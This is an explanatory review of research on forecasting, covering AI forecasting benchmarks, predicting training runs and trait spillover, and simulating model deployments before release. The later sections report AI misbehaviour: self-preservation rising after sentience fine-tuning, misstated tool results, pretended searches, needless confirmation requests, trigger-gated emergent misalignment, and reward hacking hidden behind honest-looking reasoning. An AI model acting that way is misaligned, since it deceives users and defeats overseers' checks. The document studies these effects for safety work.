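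*Leaks* are a bigger problem for the AIA and BLF results, because both come mainly from questions whose answers were already known. The systems were supposed to see only older pages. In an audit of half of BLF's questions, a second model flagged only 21 of the 1,377 search results that had passed the filter, but these affected 14 of the 200 questions. If the leaks had made all 14 forecasts perfect, and those questions were of average difficulty, the Brier score would have fallen by 7%. The AIA system's reported score on past ForecastBench questions was 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. That is a 3% difference, so a few leaks could decide which scores better. ForecastBench's live rounds and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

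Entrants may also be copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market in August 2026, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017.

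Without that correction, both leads would be significant. Dominus argues that they deserve a separate test because others had already singled them out. The argument is weak for Cassi's system, which attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard. It is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start, but their score on market questions is based on only 57 that have resolved.

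The test also puts entrants at a disadvantage, because it compares them with the market price from the day the forecasts were due, while they saw a price that was ten days older. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843 (lower is better), so an entrant who copied the displayed price would have done worse than the market. About a quarter of the leaderboard entries beat the older price, though some may have done so by luck. In Murphy's results, BLF's index was 2.3 points above the market's on market questions, which was not a significant difference, but BLF clearly beat a simple base rate on dataset questions.

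### Why a tie does not reveal the floor

A forecaster can be calibrated, giving probabilities that match how often events happen, and still know very little, as with the hidden bit. For example, *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) describes a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance. Markets are often described as accurate because they are calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million resolved questions that found they were calibrated overall, with some systematic errors in important areas.

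The same can happen with less obvious forecasts. Suppose a market gives 30% to each event in a large group, half of which really have a 10% chance and half a 50% chance. On average 30% of them happen, so the market is calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would score 0.17. Someone who saw only the market's prices and the results could not detect this 0.04 difference.

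Combining forecasts can show that a market price leaves room for improvement. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It did slightly worse than the market alone, but a combination of the two did better than the market. Unless leaks caused the gain, the public news and the price together supported a better forecast than the price alone. The market's error was then above the lowest level that the available information allowed, either because the market lacked some of that information or because it failed to use it.

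Human forecasters may also beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. Errors in related races tend to go the same way, so the 16 races amount to fewer independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. A single correct judgement about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

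Some builders of AI forecasting systems claim much larger gains. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Such profits would suggest that the market's prices left out useful information, but stories of successful traders are weak evidence without a count of those who lost money.

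### Is there much room above trained humans?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams that use simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This would be true if good forecasters already extracted nearly everything public information reveals about such events, because more computation could then help AI systems match them but not get far ahead.

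The results so far fit that prediction. AI systems have matched expert humans on both ForecastBench and Metaculus, but they have no clear lead on questions that need judgement. Their stronger results on dataset questions do not contradict the prediction, because looking up figures and base rates helps answer many of those questions.

But a system that was overtaking the experts would also be level with them at some point. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and one more point by the summer. The summer result could mean that they have reached a ceiling, or that one season has too few questions to show further progress. In spring the 95% interval extended 3.6 points either side of the average, so even a three-point lead for the bots would not have been statistically significant.

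The Metaculus results also suggest that the Pros have not reached the floor. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the two teams' forecasts must have differed. Averaging those forecasts would therefore probably improve on the Pros' accuracy, using only public information. Metaculus could measure the improvement, because both teams answered the same questions. A small improvement would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though humans and bots could still be making the same mistakes.

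AI progress may be one such blind spot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss could easily be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Comparing human forecasts with AI forecasts would not have revealed these errors, because both underestimated progress.

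### How accuracy changes as the event approaches

Forecasts usually improve as an event gets closer, mainly because new information arrives. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured this on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses prediction markets, and found that Brier scores generally improved for both models and markets as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market when more time remained, but the market was more accurate near the end because traders reacted faster to news. Part of that late advantage arose because some sports markets stay open during the match.

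ForecastBench shows the value of newer information over a slightly longer period. The market's Brier score fell by 9% over the ten days between the displayed price and the due date. The change can be much larger on a single question. In the last week of the Kansas Senate race, the Democrat's chance on Polymarket rose from 38% to 53%. The Democrat won, so the rise reduced the market's squared error from 0.38 to 0.22. The superforecasters had already given 52% at the start of that week, so some of the information behind the rise may have been available earlier.

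These results do not establish a forecast horizon, the point at which a forecast stops beating a simple base rate. Finding it would require scores for the same kinds of questions at one week, one month and several months, together with the base rate for each. The study that Tabarrok quotes covers questions from hours to years ahead, but good calibration across all of them does not show how fast accuracy declines, because a forecaster can stay calibrated at long range by moving every probability towards the base rate.

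### Forecasting the effect of a decision

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but someone checking an AI system's plan needs to know what will happen if the system carries it out. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago and found that AI systems did much worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

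Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead about cause and effect. For example, a weak economy might help the opposition win an election and stay weak afterward. "If the opposition wins, the economy will probably be weak" would then be a good forecast, even though the victory didn't cause the weakness. An AI system could forecast outcomes for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who won. This takes more computation, and it works only if the system includes the circumstances that matter.

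In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a civilization-building strategy game. Alexander explains that researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times. The spread of results after the same decision shows how much chance matters, and the difference between the averages for two decisions gives the causal effect. Researchers can then check an AI system's forecast against both, although they still have to find out whether skill in the game carries over to real decisions.

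## Predicting what a training run will produce

Researchers can repeat a training run from the same starting model, change one setting and compare the results. They can also examine an unfinished run before paying for the rest of it.

Before a run starts, its developers know the starting model, the training data, the code and the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. These and the random seed, which fixes the program's random choices, determine the result, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware. The forecast is therefore limited in principle by compute. But the only known way to calculate the exact result is to carry out the training, so a useful forecast has to use a faster, approximate method. If nobody has picked the seed yet, the forecaster also has to treat its effects as random.

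Early in a run, the developers also have the first part of its training curve. They still don't know how much a different seed would have changed the result, or how behavior learned from the training examples will carry over to other situations.

### The first fifth of the curve

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such shortcuts on 682 runs from public logs. There were 150 runs each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), plus 232 "community" runs that 184 authors had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of the code, then predicts the curve at eight later points. The curve shows the loss for pretraining and fine-tuning, and mostly the reward for RL.

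Losses and rewards have different scales, so the researchers divide each forecaster's average error on a run by the error from simply repeating the last observed value. The skill score is

S = 1 − (geometric mean of these ratios)

A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. A score of 0.66 means the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value.

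| Forecaster | Loss curves | RL rewards | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The best curve fitter on loss curves is LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates from the numbers alone, with no information about the experiment. It scored close to the best of the 11 language models, so most of the information they used was probably in the shape of the curve. But the language models needed less of the curve. With only 10% of a run, the two in the table scored 0.51 to 0.54 on a subset of the questions, and LC-PFN scored 0.18.

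Rewards are noisier, and background knowledge helped more in predicting them. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.33 to 0.43 when it had the description and code. Other models used the same material poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning losses but scored −0.15 on rewards, worse than repeating the last value. Both models had the same inputs, so missing inputs cannot explain the difference.

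Sparse, noisy logs explain much of the drop on community runs, and further analysis cannot recover the measurements they lack. The community logs had about 7 measurements in each stretch of the curve, compared with 59 in the other logs. The researchers thinned the denser logs to match, added comparable noise, and fitted the best smooth curve they could find in hindsight. This reproduced 95% of the difference in that curve's error between the two sets.

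### Past runs helped more than effort

Zhao and colleagues then varied the information and the effort separately, as in the first two tests in the table of diagnostic tests. To add information, they searched a database of 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings and put their complete curves into GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt. They excluded runs from the same sweep, a set of experiments that differ in only one or two settings. Adding the past runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%. In a database of only 17 runs, the nearest run was usually less similar, so the error fell by only about 10%, which could have been chance.

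A curve fitter called FT-PFN scored 0.82 when given the same three past runs and the settings, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain did not depend on a language model.

The researchers increased the effort by letting Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work as agents for up to twenty turns, with the files and a Python sandbox. Some could also search the literature. The agents opened the code and fitted curves. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer but changed their skill by at most 0.11. Only Claude Opus 5 clearly improved, and only on fine-tuning runs. Lack of information seems to have limited these models more than lack of computation, although twenty turns with a sandbox is only one way to use more computation.

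A forecaster with unlimited computation could rerun past training runs if it had their code and data. The curves from those runs would then only save it work, like the private key in the encrypted-bit example. In practice, a past run is valuable because it is an experiment somebody has already paid for.

A model can also learn from past runs before it predicts new ones. The researchers fine-tuned a small open 2-billion-parameter model on 918 public runs. Its skill rose from 0.58 to 0.69 on pretraining runs and from 0.18 to 0.61 on fine-tuning runs, about level with Claude Opus 5. Some of the training runs were related to the test runs, which could have inflated the result. But on 129 runs that appeared later, the small model scored 0.72 and the two large models scored 0.74, so most of its skill doesn't seem to come from that overlap.

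The same recipe failed on rewards. On the RL test set, none of these trained models beat a prediction that repeated the last value, and a 9-billion-parameter version got worse with more examples, its score falling from −0.08 to −0.64. A model trained later with a different recipe scored 0.22 on a separate set of RL runs, so the failure was at least partly due to the original recipe.

### Knowing what a change will do

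To test knowledge of training more directly, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models. In half of the runs, a code change froze the model's embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, after the part of the loss curve that forecasters could see. The forecasters predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right about all 36 pairs that differed in this change, while picking the run with the lower loss at the end of the visible curve was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

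The description included the necessary fact here, but using it required knowledge of how embeddings affect training. All 36 pairs involve the same change, so correctly judging once that freezing does harm would have been enough to get every pair right. On 33 pairs that differed in the length of the final phase, when the learning rate falls, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

Another task shows that models don't always use the information they have when forecasting. Given two finished curves and two sets of settings, the strongest models matched them correctly in 82% to 86% of cases, but matching them using the models' own forecasts gave results near chance. More past runs would not necessarily fix this, since the models evidently had some of the information already.

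On the 129 later runs, the best forecaster, a collection of decision trees trained on past runs rather than a language model, scored 0.76. The best smooth curve fitted in hindsight scored 0.90. A smooth forecast misses the random fluctuations that account for the last 0.10. The 0.14 gap between the forecaster and the fitted curve could come from missing information or poor use of it.

### Failures arrive with little warning

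The same study tested whether a forecaster could tell 100 runs that later failed from 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training budget away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the failure was 10% of the budget away, the language models did so only 61% to 67% of the time.

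This works poorly as an alarm system. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method, a set of decision trees using simple statistics of the curve, caught 41% of failures. Language models given the full description did slightly worse. One threshold rule did better, but it used the same quantity that had been used to label 38 of the 100 failures.

Since different methods all failed, the curve probably contains little warning. A run's weights, gradients and sample outputs might contain more. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, report that the main part of the weight changes during RL evolves almost linearly. They extrapolated a model's final weights from a short early stretch of training, and the extrapolated weights kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But these runs went well, and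 linear extrapolation is a poor way to predict a sudden collapse.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Loss and reward are averages over the training task, so a developer can forecast both accurately and still be surprised by how the model behaves outside that task.

The best-known surprise is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues discovered. They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then misbehaved on many subjects that had nothing to do with code. When the training data contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the models misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have found nothing wrong. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) lists emergent misalignment among several ways generalization has surprised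 researchers.

Before the original experiment, the researchers had the starting model and every training example, which were all the inputs needed to produce the effect. But they had no way to predict the effect without running the training.

Seeing misalignment emerge in one experiment did not let researchers predict whether it would emerge in the next, either. Anthropic researchers reported broad misalignment in models that had learned *reward hacking*, exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to hack consistently, but the broader misbehaviour appeared in only some tests. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which reviews these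 studies, the broader misbehaviour did not appear reliably across models or even across runs. The same review describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant games its instructions. Only some of those models became misaligned in other ways.

The institute also found an unexpected effect of the penalty that developers often add during RL to keep a model close to its starting point. Models trained with this penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

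### How training one trait shifts others

A *propensity* is a model's tendency towards a kind of behaviour, such as flattery or power-seeking, across many situations. Hunter and colleagues strengthened 24 propensities one at a time and measured the side effects on the other 23, which they call *spillover*.

The experiments used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They strengthened each trait in one of four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or RL with a score for the trait as the reward. Another language model then judged the answers to at least 100 test questions per trait.

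Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the intended change, and some of it was worrying. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient increased its self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased willingness to comply with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. Each figure is an average over the three models, which all moved in the same direction.

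The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. Each correlation below is between the ranks of the predicted and actual shifts.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average shift from fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
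| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The shift in the opposite direction, from trait B to trait A | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, test questions, system prompts and scoring rules, but saw no results. Telling it to apply a particular theory of generalization made little difference, and no theory clearly improved on its unguided judgement.

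The gap between 0.35 for Claude's forecasts and 0.71 for the other models' results shows that Claude missed a predictable pattern. If the shifts had been mostly chance, the results of fine-tuning one model could not have predicted the results for another, because the chance events in the two runs were unrelated. By the squared correlations, which give a rough measure, the other models' results account for about half of the variation in rank, and Claude's forecasts for about an eighth.

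A better reasoner might not have closed the gap from the same material. Part of the pattern is a general drift that hardly depends on the trait being trained. Fine-tuning on almost anything made Qwen3.5-9B more like its base version, apparently by undoing some of the training that had turned it into an assistant. The model claimed to be sentient more often, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Averaging the shifts from other traits captures this drift and reaches 0.58 without using any information about which trait is being trained. Claude made one set of forecasts for all three models and had not seen how Qwen differed from its base version, so it lacked information that a few easy measurements would have supplied.

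Another part may come from the training examples. All three models learned from the same answers, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an answer meant to show cooperation also has a tone and a level of confidence. Hunter and colleagues cannot separate the effect of these cues from how the models generalize. The distinction matters less to a developer who plans to train a larger model on the same data, because a rehearsal on a smaller model would include both effects.

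The rehearsal has to use the same training method as the real run, though. Spillover from RL correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from fine-tuning on the same model, but at 0.63 with spillover from RL on the other models. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so it's unclear whether a 9-billion-parameter model can stand in for them.

### When only the seed changes

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once. The half of the variation that the other models' results don't explain could come from real differences between models, errors by the judge, or chance. Repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds would show how much comes from chance, and therefore how accurate the forecasts could be at best.

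The random seed has very little effect on a run's final loss. In the first of Zhao and colleagues' controlled sweeps, runs that differed only in their seed had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. The code change in their experiment had an effect almost twenty times as large.

Behaviour can vary far more. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs of an unusual form of RL in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave each of its own answers a reward from 0 to 9. All the runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but half used one wording of the request for a rating and half used another. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and denied having feelings. After training, one version talked about feelings as a person would, one had become a Party loyalist, one produced hyphenated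 nonsense, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

Zhong calls this a toy project, and the set-up probably exaggerates the role of chance. A model that happens to rate one style highly will produce more of it and then rate more of it highly, much as early downloads led to later ones in the Music Lab experiment. A fixed grader would break that loop. Still, someone who knew the model, the prompts, their order and the code could not have predicted which persona a given run would produce without running it with the same seed.

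As with tweets, averages over many cases can be easier to predict than single cases. Zhao and colleagues found this when they also tried to forecast the progress of AI research agents on a task. No method beat repeating the last value when forecasting from the early part of a single agent's run. But GPT-5.6 Sol, given the early parts of all the runs on a task, predicted their median final score with a skill of 0.33. However, a developer who will train and release only one model needs a prediction for that particular model.

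### Which traits reinforcement learning favours

Some features of the outcome may be predictable even if individual runs are not. In RL, a model produces several answers to a prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any habit that tends to appear in high-scoring answers will become more common, even if the reward does not depend on it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, such as 1 for flattery and 0 for no flattery. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

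ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose 20% of answers contain flattery, and a training step makes those answers 5% more likely on average. Flattery then rises to 21%, and the covariance is 0.01. If no answer contains flattery, s is always zero and selection has nothing to work on. (For traits measured inside the network, a further term is needed, because the same answer can have a different score after the update.)

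The researchers checked the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They measured sycophancy by how often a wrong suggestion pulled the model towards it. Adding up the covariances over 100 training steps closely reproduced the measured changes.

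That agreement is only partly a forecast, because the equation is an identity, true of any update, and ω is known only after the step. Predicting a whole run requires estimating in advance how common a trait is and how much reward comes with it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to make such predictions across 318 post-training runs. Before RL began, the developers measured how often each behaviour appeared and how well answers containing it scored. The two measurements together predicted how common the behaviour would become better than its initial frequency alone. The developers could then filter the data or change the reward to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting before they spread.

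Rare behaviours are the difficult ones to predict. Suppose each batch of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 1.05. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them after 94 batches, and one that starts in 0.01% takes 189, only about twice as many. But a developer would have to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour even once. In this case, the developer can get the missing information by using compute to generate and check those answers.

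The trait that worries alignment researchers most is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. Such a model may behave well when it expects good behavior to be rewarded and differently when it doesn't. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking would become more common than ordinary skills. In the toy model, each task has its own local skill, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, while reward-seeking can help on every task. Each added task therefore strengthens reward-seeking on all tasks, but strengthens local skills mostly on that task. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

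The conclusion depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the skills it competes with. Commenters pointed out that arithmetic and careful reasoning also help on many tasks, so varied training might favour those instead.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Measurements like these could help check the toy model's prediction about variety. If that prediction is right, developers could forecast the direction of the change from a description of the training tasks, without knowing the seed.

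The evidence on real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one RL run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size, data and amount of RL, any of which might explain the different results. Testing the prediction about variety would require training copies of one model with the same amount of computation on different numbers of tasks, and repeating each run with several seeds.

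## Predicting what a finished model will do in use

After training, a developer who holds the model's weights can answer many questions about its behaviour by running it. The weights, the input, the replies from any tools and the random seed determine the output, apart from small rounding differences.

Before release, the developer doesn't know what users will type. Many models also use tools such as web browsers and code repositories, whose contents change. A model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Repeated runs show how often each kind of answer appears, but not which one a particular user will get. Future prompts and tool contents are missing information, while the random draw acts as noise for anyone who doesn't know the seed.

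### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, from 1951, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers what programs do, not how their code looks, so it applies to a property like "never harms anyone." Given any program, we could build an AI system that first runs it, then does harm if the program finishes, and not otherwise. A perfect safety checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

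A 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence. In an essay on the limits of predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the paper proves less than it seems to. No procedure can recognize every program that works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. A checker can avoid the theorem's limit by covering only some programs or by sometimes returning "don't know".

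A time limit also avoids the problem. Whether a model does harm within its first million steps on a given input is decidable, because a developer can run it for a million steps and check. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so in principle a developer could try them all. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so the obstacle in practice is compute.

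Finite tests can provide statistical evidence about untested prompts, but not proof. If a developer tests a model on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the population of prompts that users will send, and sees no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that population is below one in 1,000. This holds however complicated the model is. Drawing prompts from the right population is the hard part.

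### The case for pessimism

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider prediction a more basic problem than alignment, since knowing that a system is aligned requires knowing what it will tend to do. Knowing a system's goals can help with this. For example, people can predict that the Go program AlphaGo will play to win, even though they can't predict its next move. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a trained system's goals are not written down anywhere. A robot that seems to have learned to find the red square in a maze may instead have learned to prefer red floors, and might start painting the floor if someone gives it red paint.

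Their main argument is that an intelligent system cannot be certain how its own deliberation will end without going through it. A useful procedure for predicting safety would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run it on itself and learn the outcome before it finished deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure exists, because the system cannot be certain of the outcome that early.

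Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument applies only to predictions made with certainty. People can often predict their own decisions with high confidence, such as whether they will have ice cream for dinner. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want probabilistic forecasts to have provable error margins, and they see no reliable way to get them. They also cite a theorem that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. A predictor good enough to control an advanced AI might then be as complex and risky as the AI itself.

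A developer can predict some of a finished model's behavior by running an exact copy, so the predictor doesn't have to be simpler than the model. Testing the copy on randomly sampled prompts gives estimates with error margins, but those margins apply only to the population the prompts were drawn from. A copy with access to real tools can also do real damage during the test.

### Simulating a release

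OpenAI researchers described a way to sample more realistic prompts in June 2026. The method of Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
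4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind, and use the rate at which the grader finds it as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models, with names and other identifying details removed. The 20 categories of misbehaviour ranged from hateful content to claiming to work in the background. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

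| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

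Predicting how a rate will change is harder. In 13 cases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI also had results from an older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the older test predicted 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content. It had found no failures of that kind in any model, so it could not detect a change.

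The simulation's average score was no better than that of "same as last time" (p = 0.66), though it was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer for 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. When little changes, the old rate is already a close forecast, and the simulation adds errors of its own. These errors affect the direction forecasts less because those compare a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so a bias that affects both tends to cancel.

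Williams and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and scoring rules before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation afterwards, but before looking at the real rates. The simulation predicted exact rates more closely than the older test in 6 of 9 categories, but this advantage is less secure because they corrected an error in the older test's forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Why the forecasts missed

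The largest miss was the browser trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own release. If r(A→B) is the simulated rate for model A on model B's prompts, the forecast error splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / actual rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / actual rate]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changes in what users asked. The second compares the same model on the same kind of prompts in simulation and in real use, so it measures how unfaithful the simulated environment was. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for the browser trick.

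More simulated conversations would not have removed this error. Williams and colleagues suspect it arose mainly because the software that generated the test replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this mismatch. Tool use is a harder problem because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and services, and nobody can fully reconstruct the state of those services on a past day. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harms the developer wants to forecast.

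A partial solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' replies. The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used its coding agent Codex. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, and 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart. Each addition helped on its own, so the simulator had lacked information. A stronger judge might still notice differences.

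Prompts also affect the accuracy of forecasts, though they caused fewer of the largest errors. When the team replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor with as much compute as OpenAI but without its data would therefore make worse forecasts. Even OpenAI's own data go out of date. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that.

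### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred.

These predictions rely on each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the behaviour. A query with a chance of one in a thousand and a query with a chance of one in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour. Developers can estimate this probability by drawing many answers. If the behaviour is one exact answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's tokens.

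The forecast depends on how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. By a theorem of extreme value theory, the largest of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three types of distribution. The method assumes the type called Gumbel, for which the share of queries above a high score shrinks exponentially:

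ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The left side is then ln(1/n), or −ln n, so

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back to the elicitation probability pₙ gives a power law:

−ln pₙ = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 6 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1.2 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 12 to 9, and the power law multiplies it by the same factor, 0.75, for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. For the worst query in a million, −ln p is about 3.8, so the query would produce the behaviour about 2% of the time. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

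Many small risks can also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case is 63%.

In tests with requests for dangerous information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the highest actual probability 86% of the time. Across all the models and sample sizes in that experiment, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

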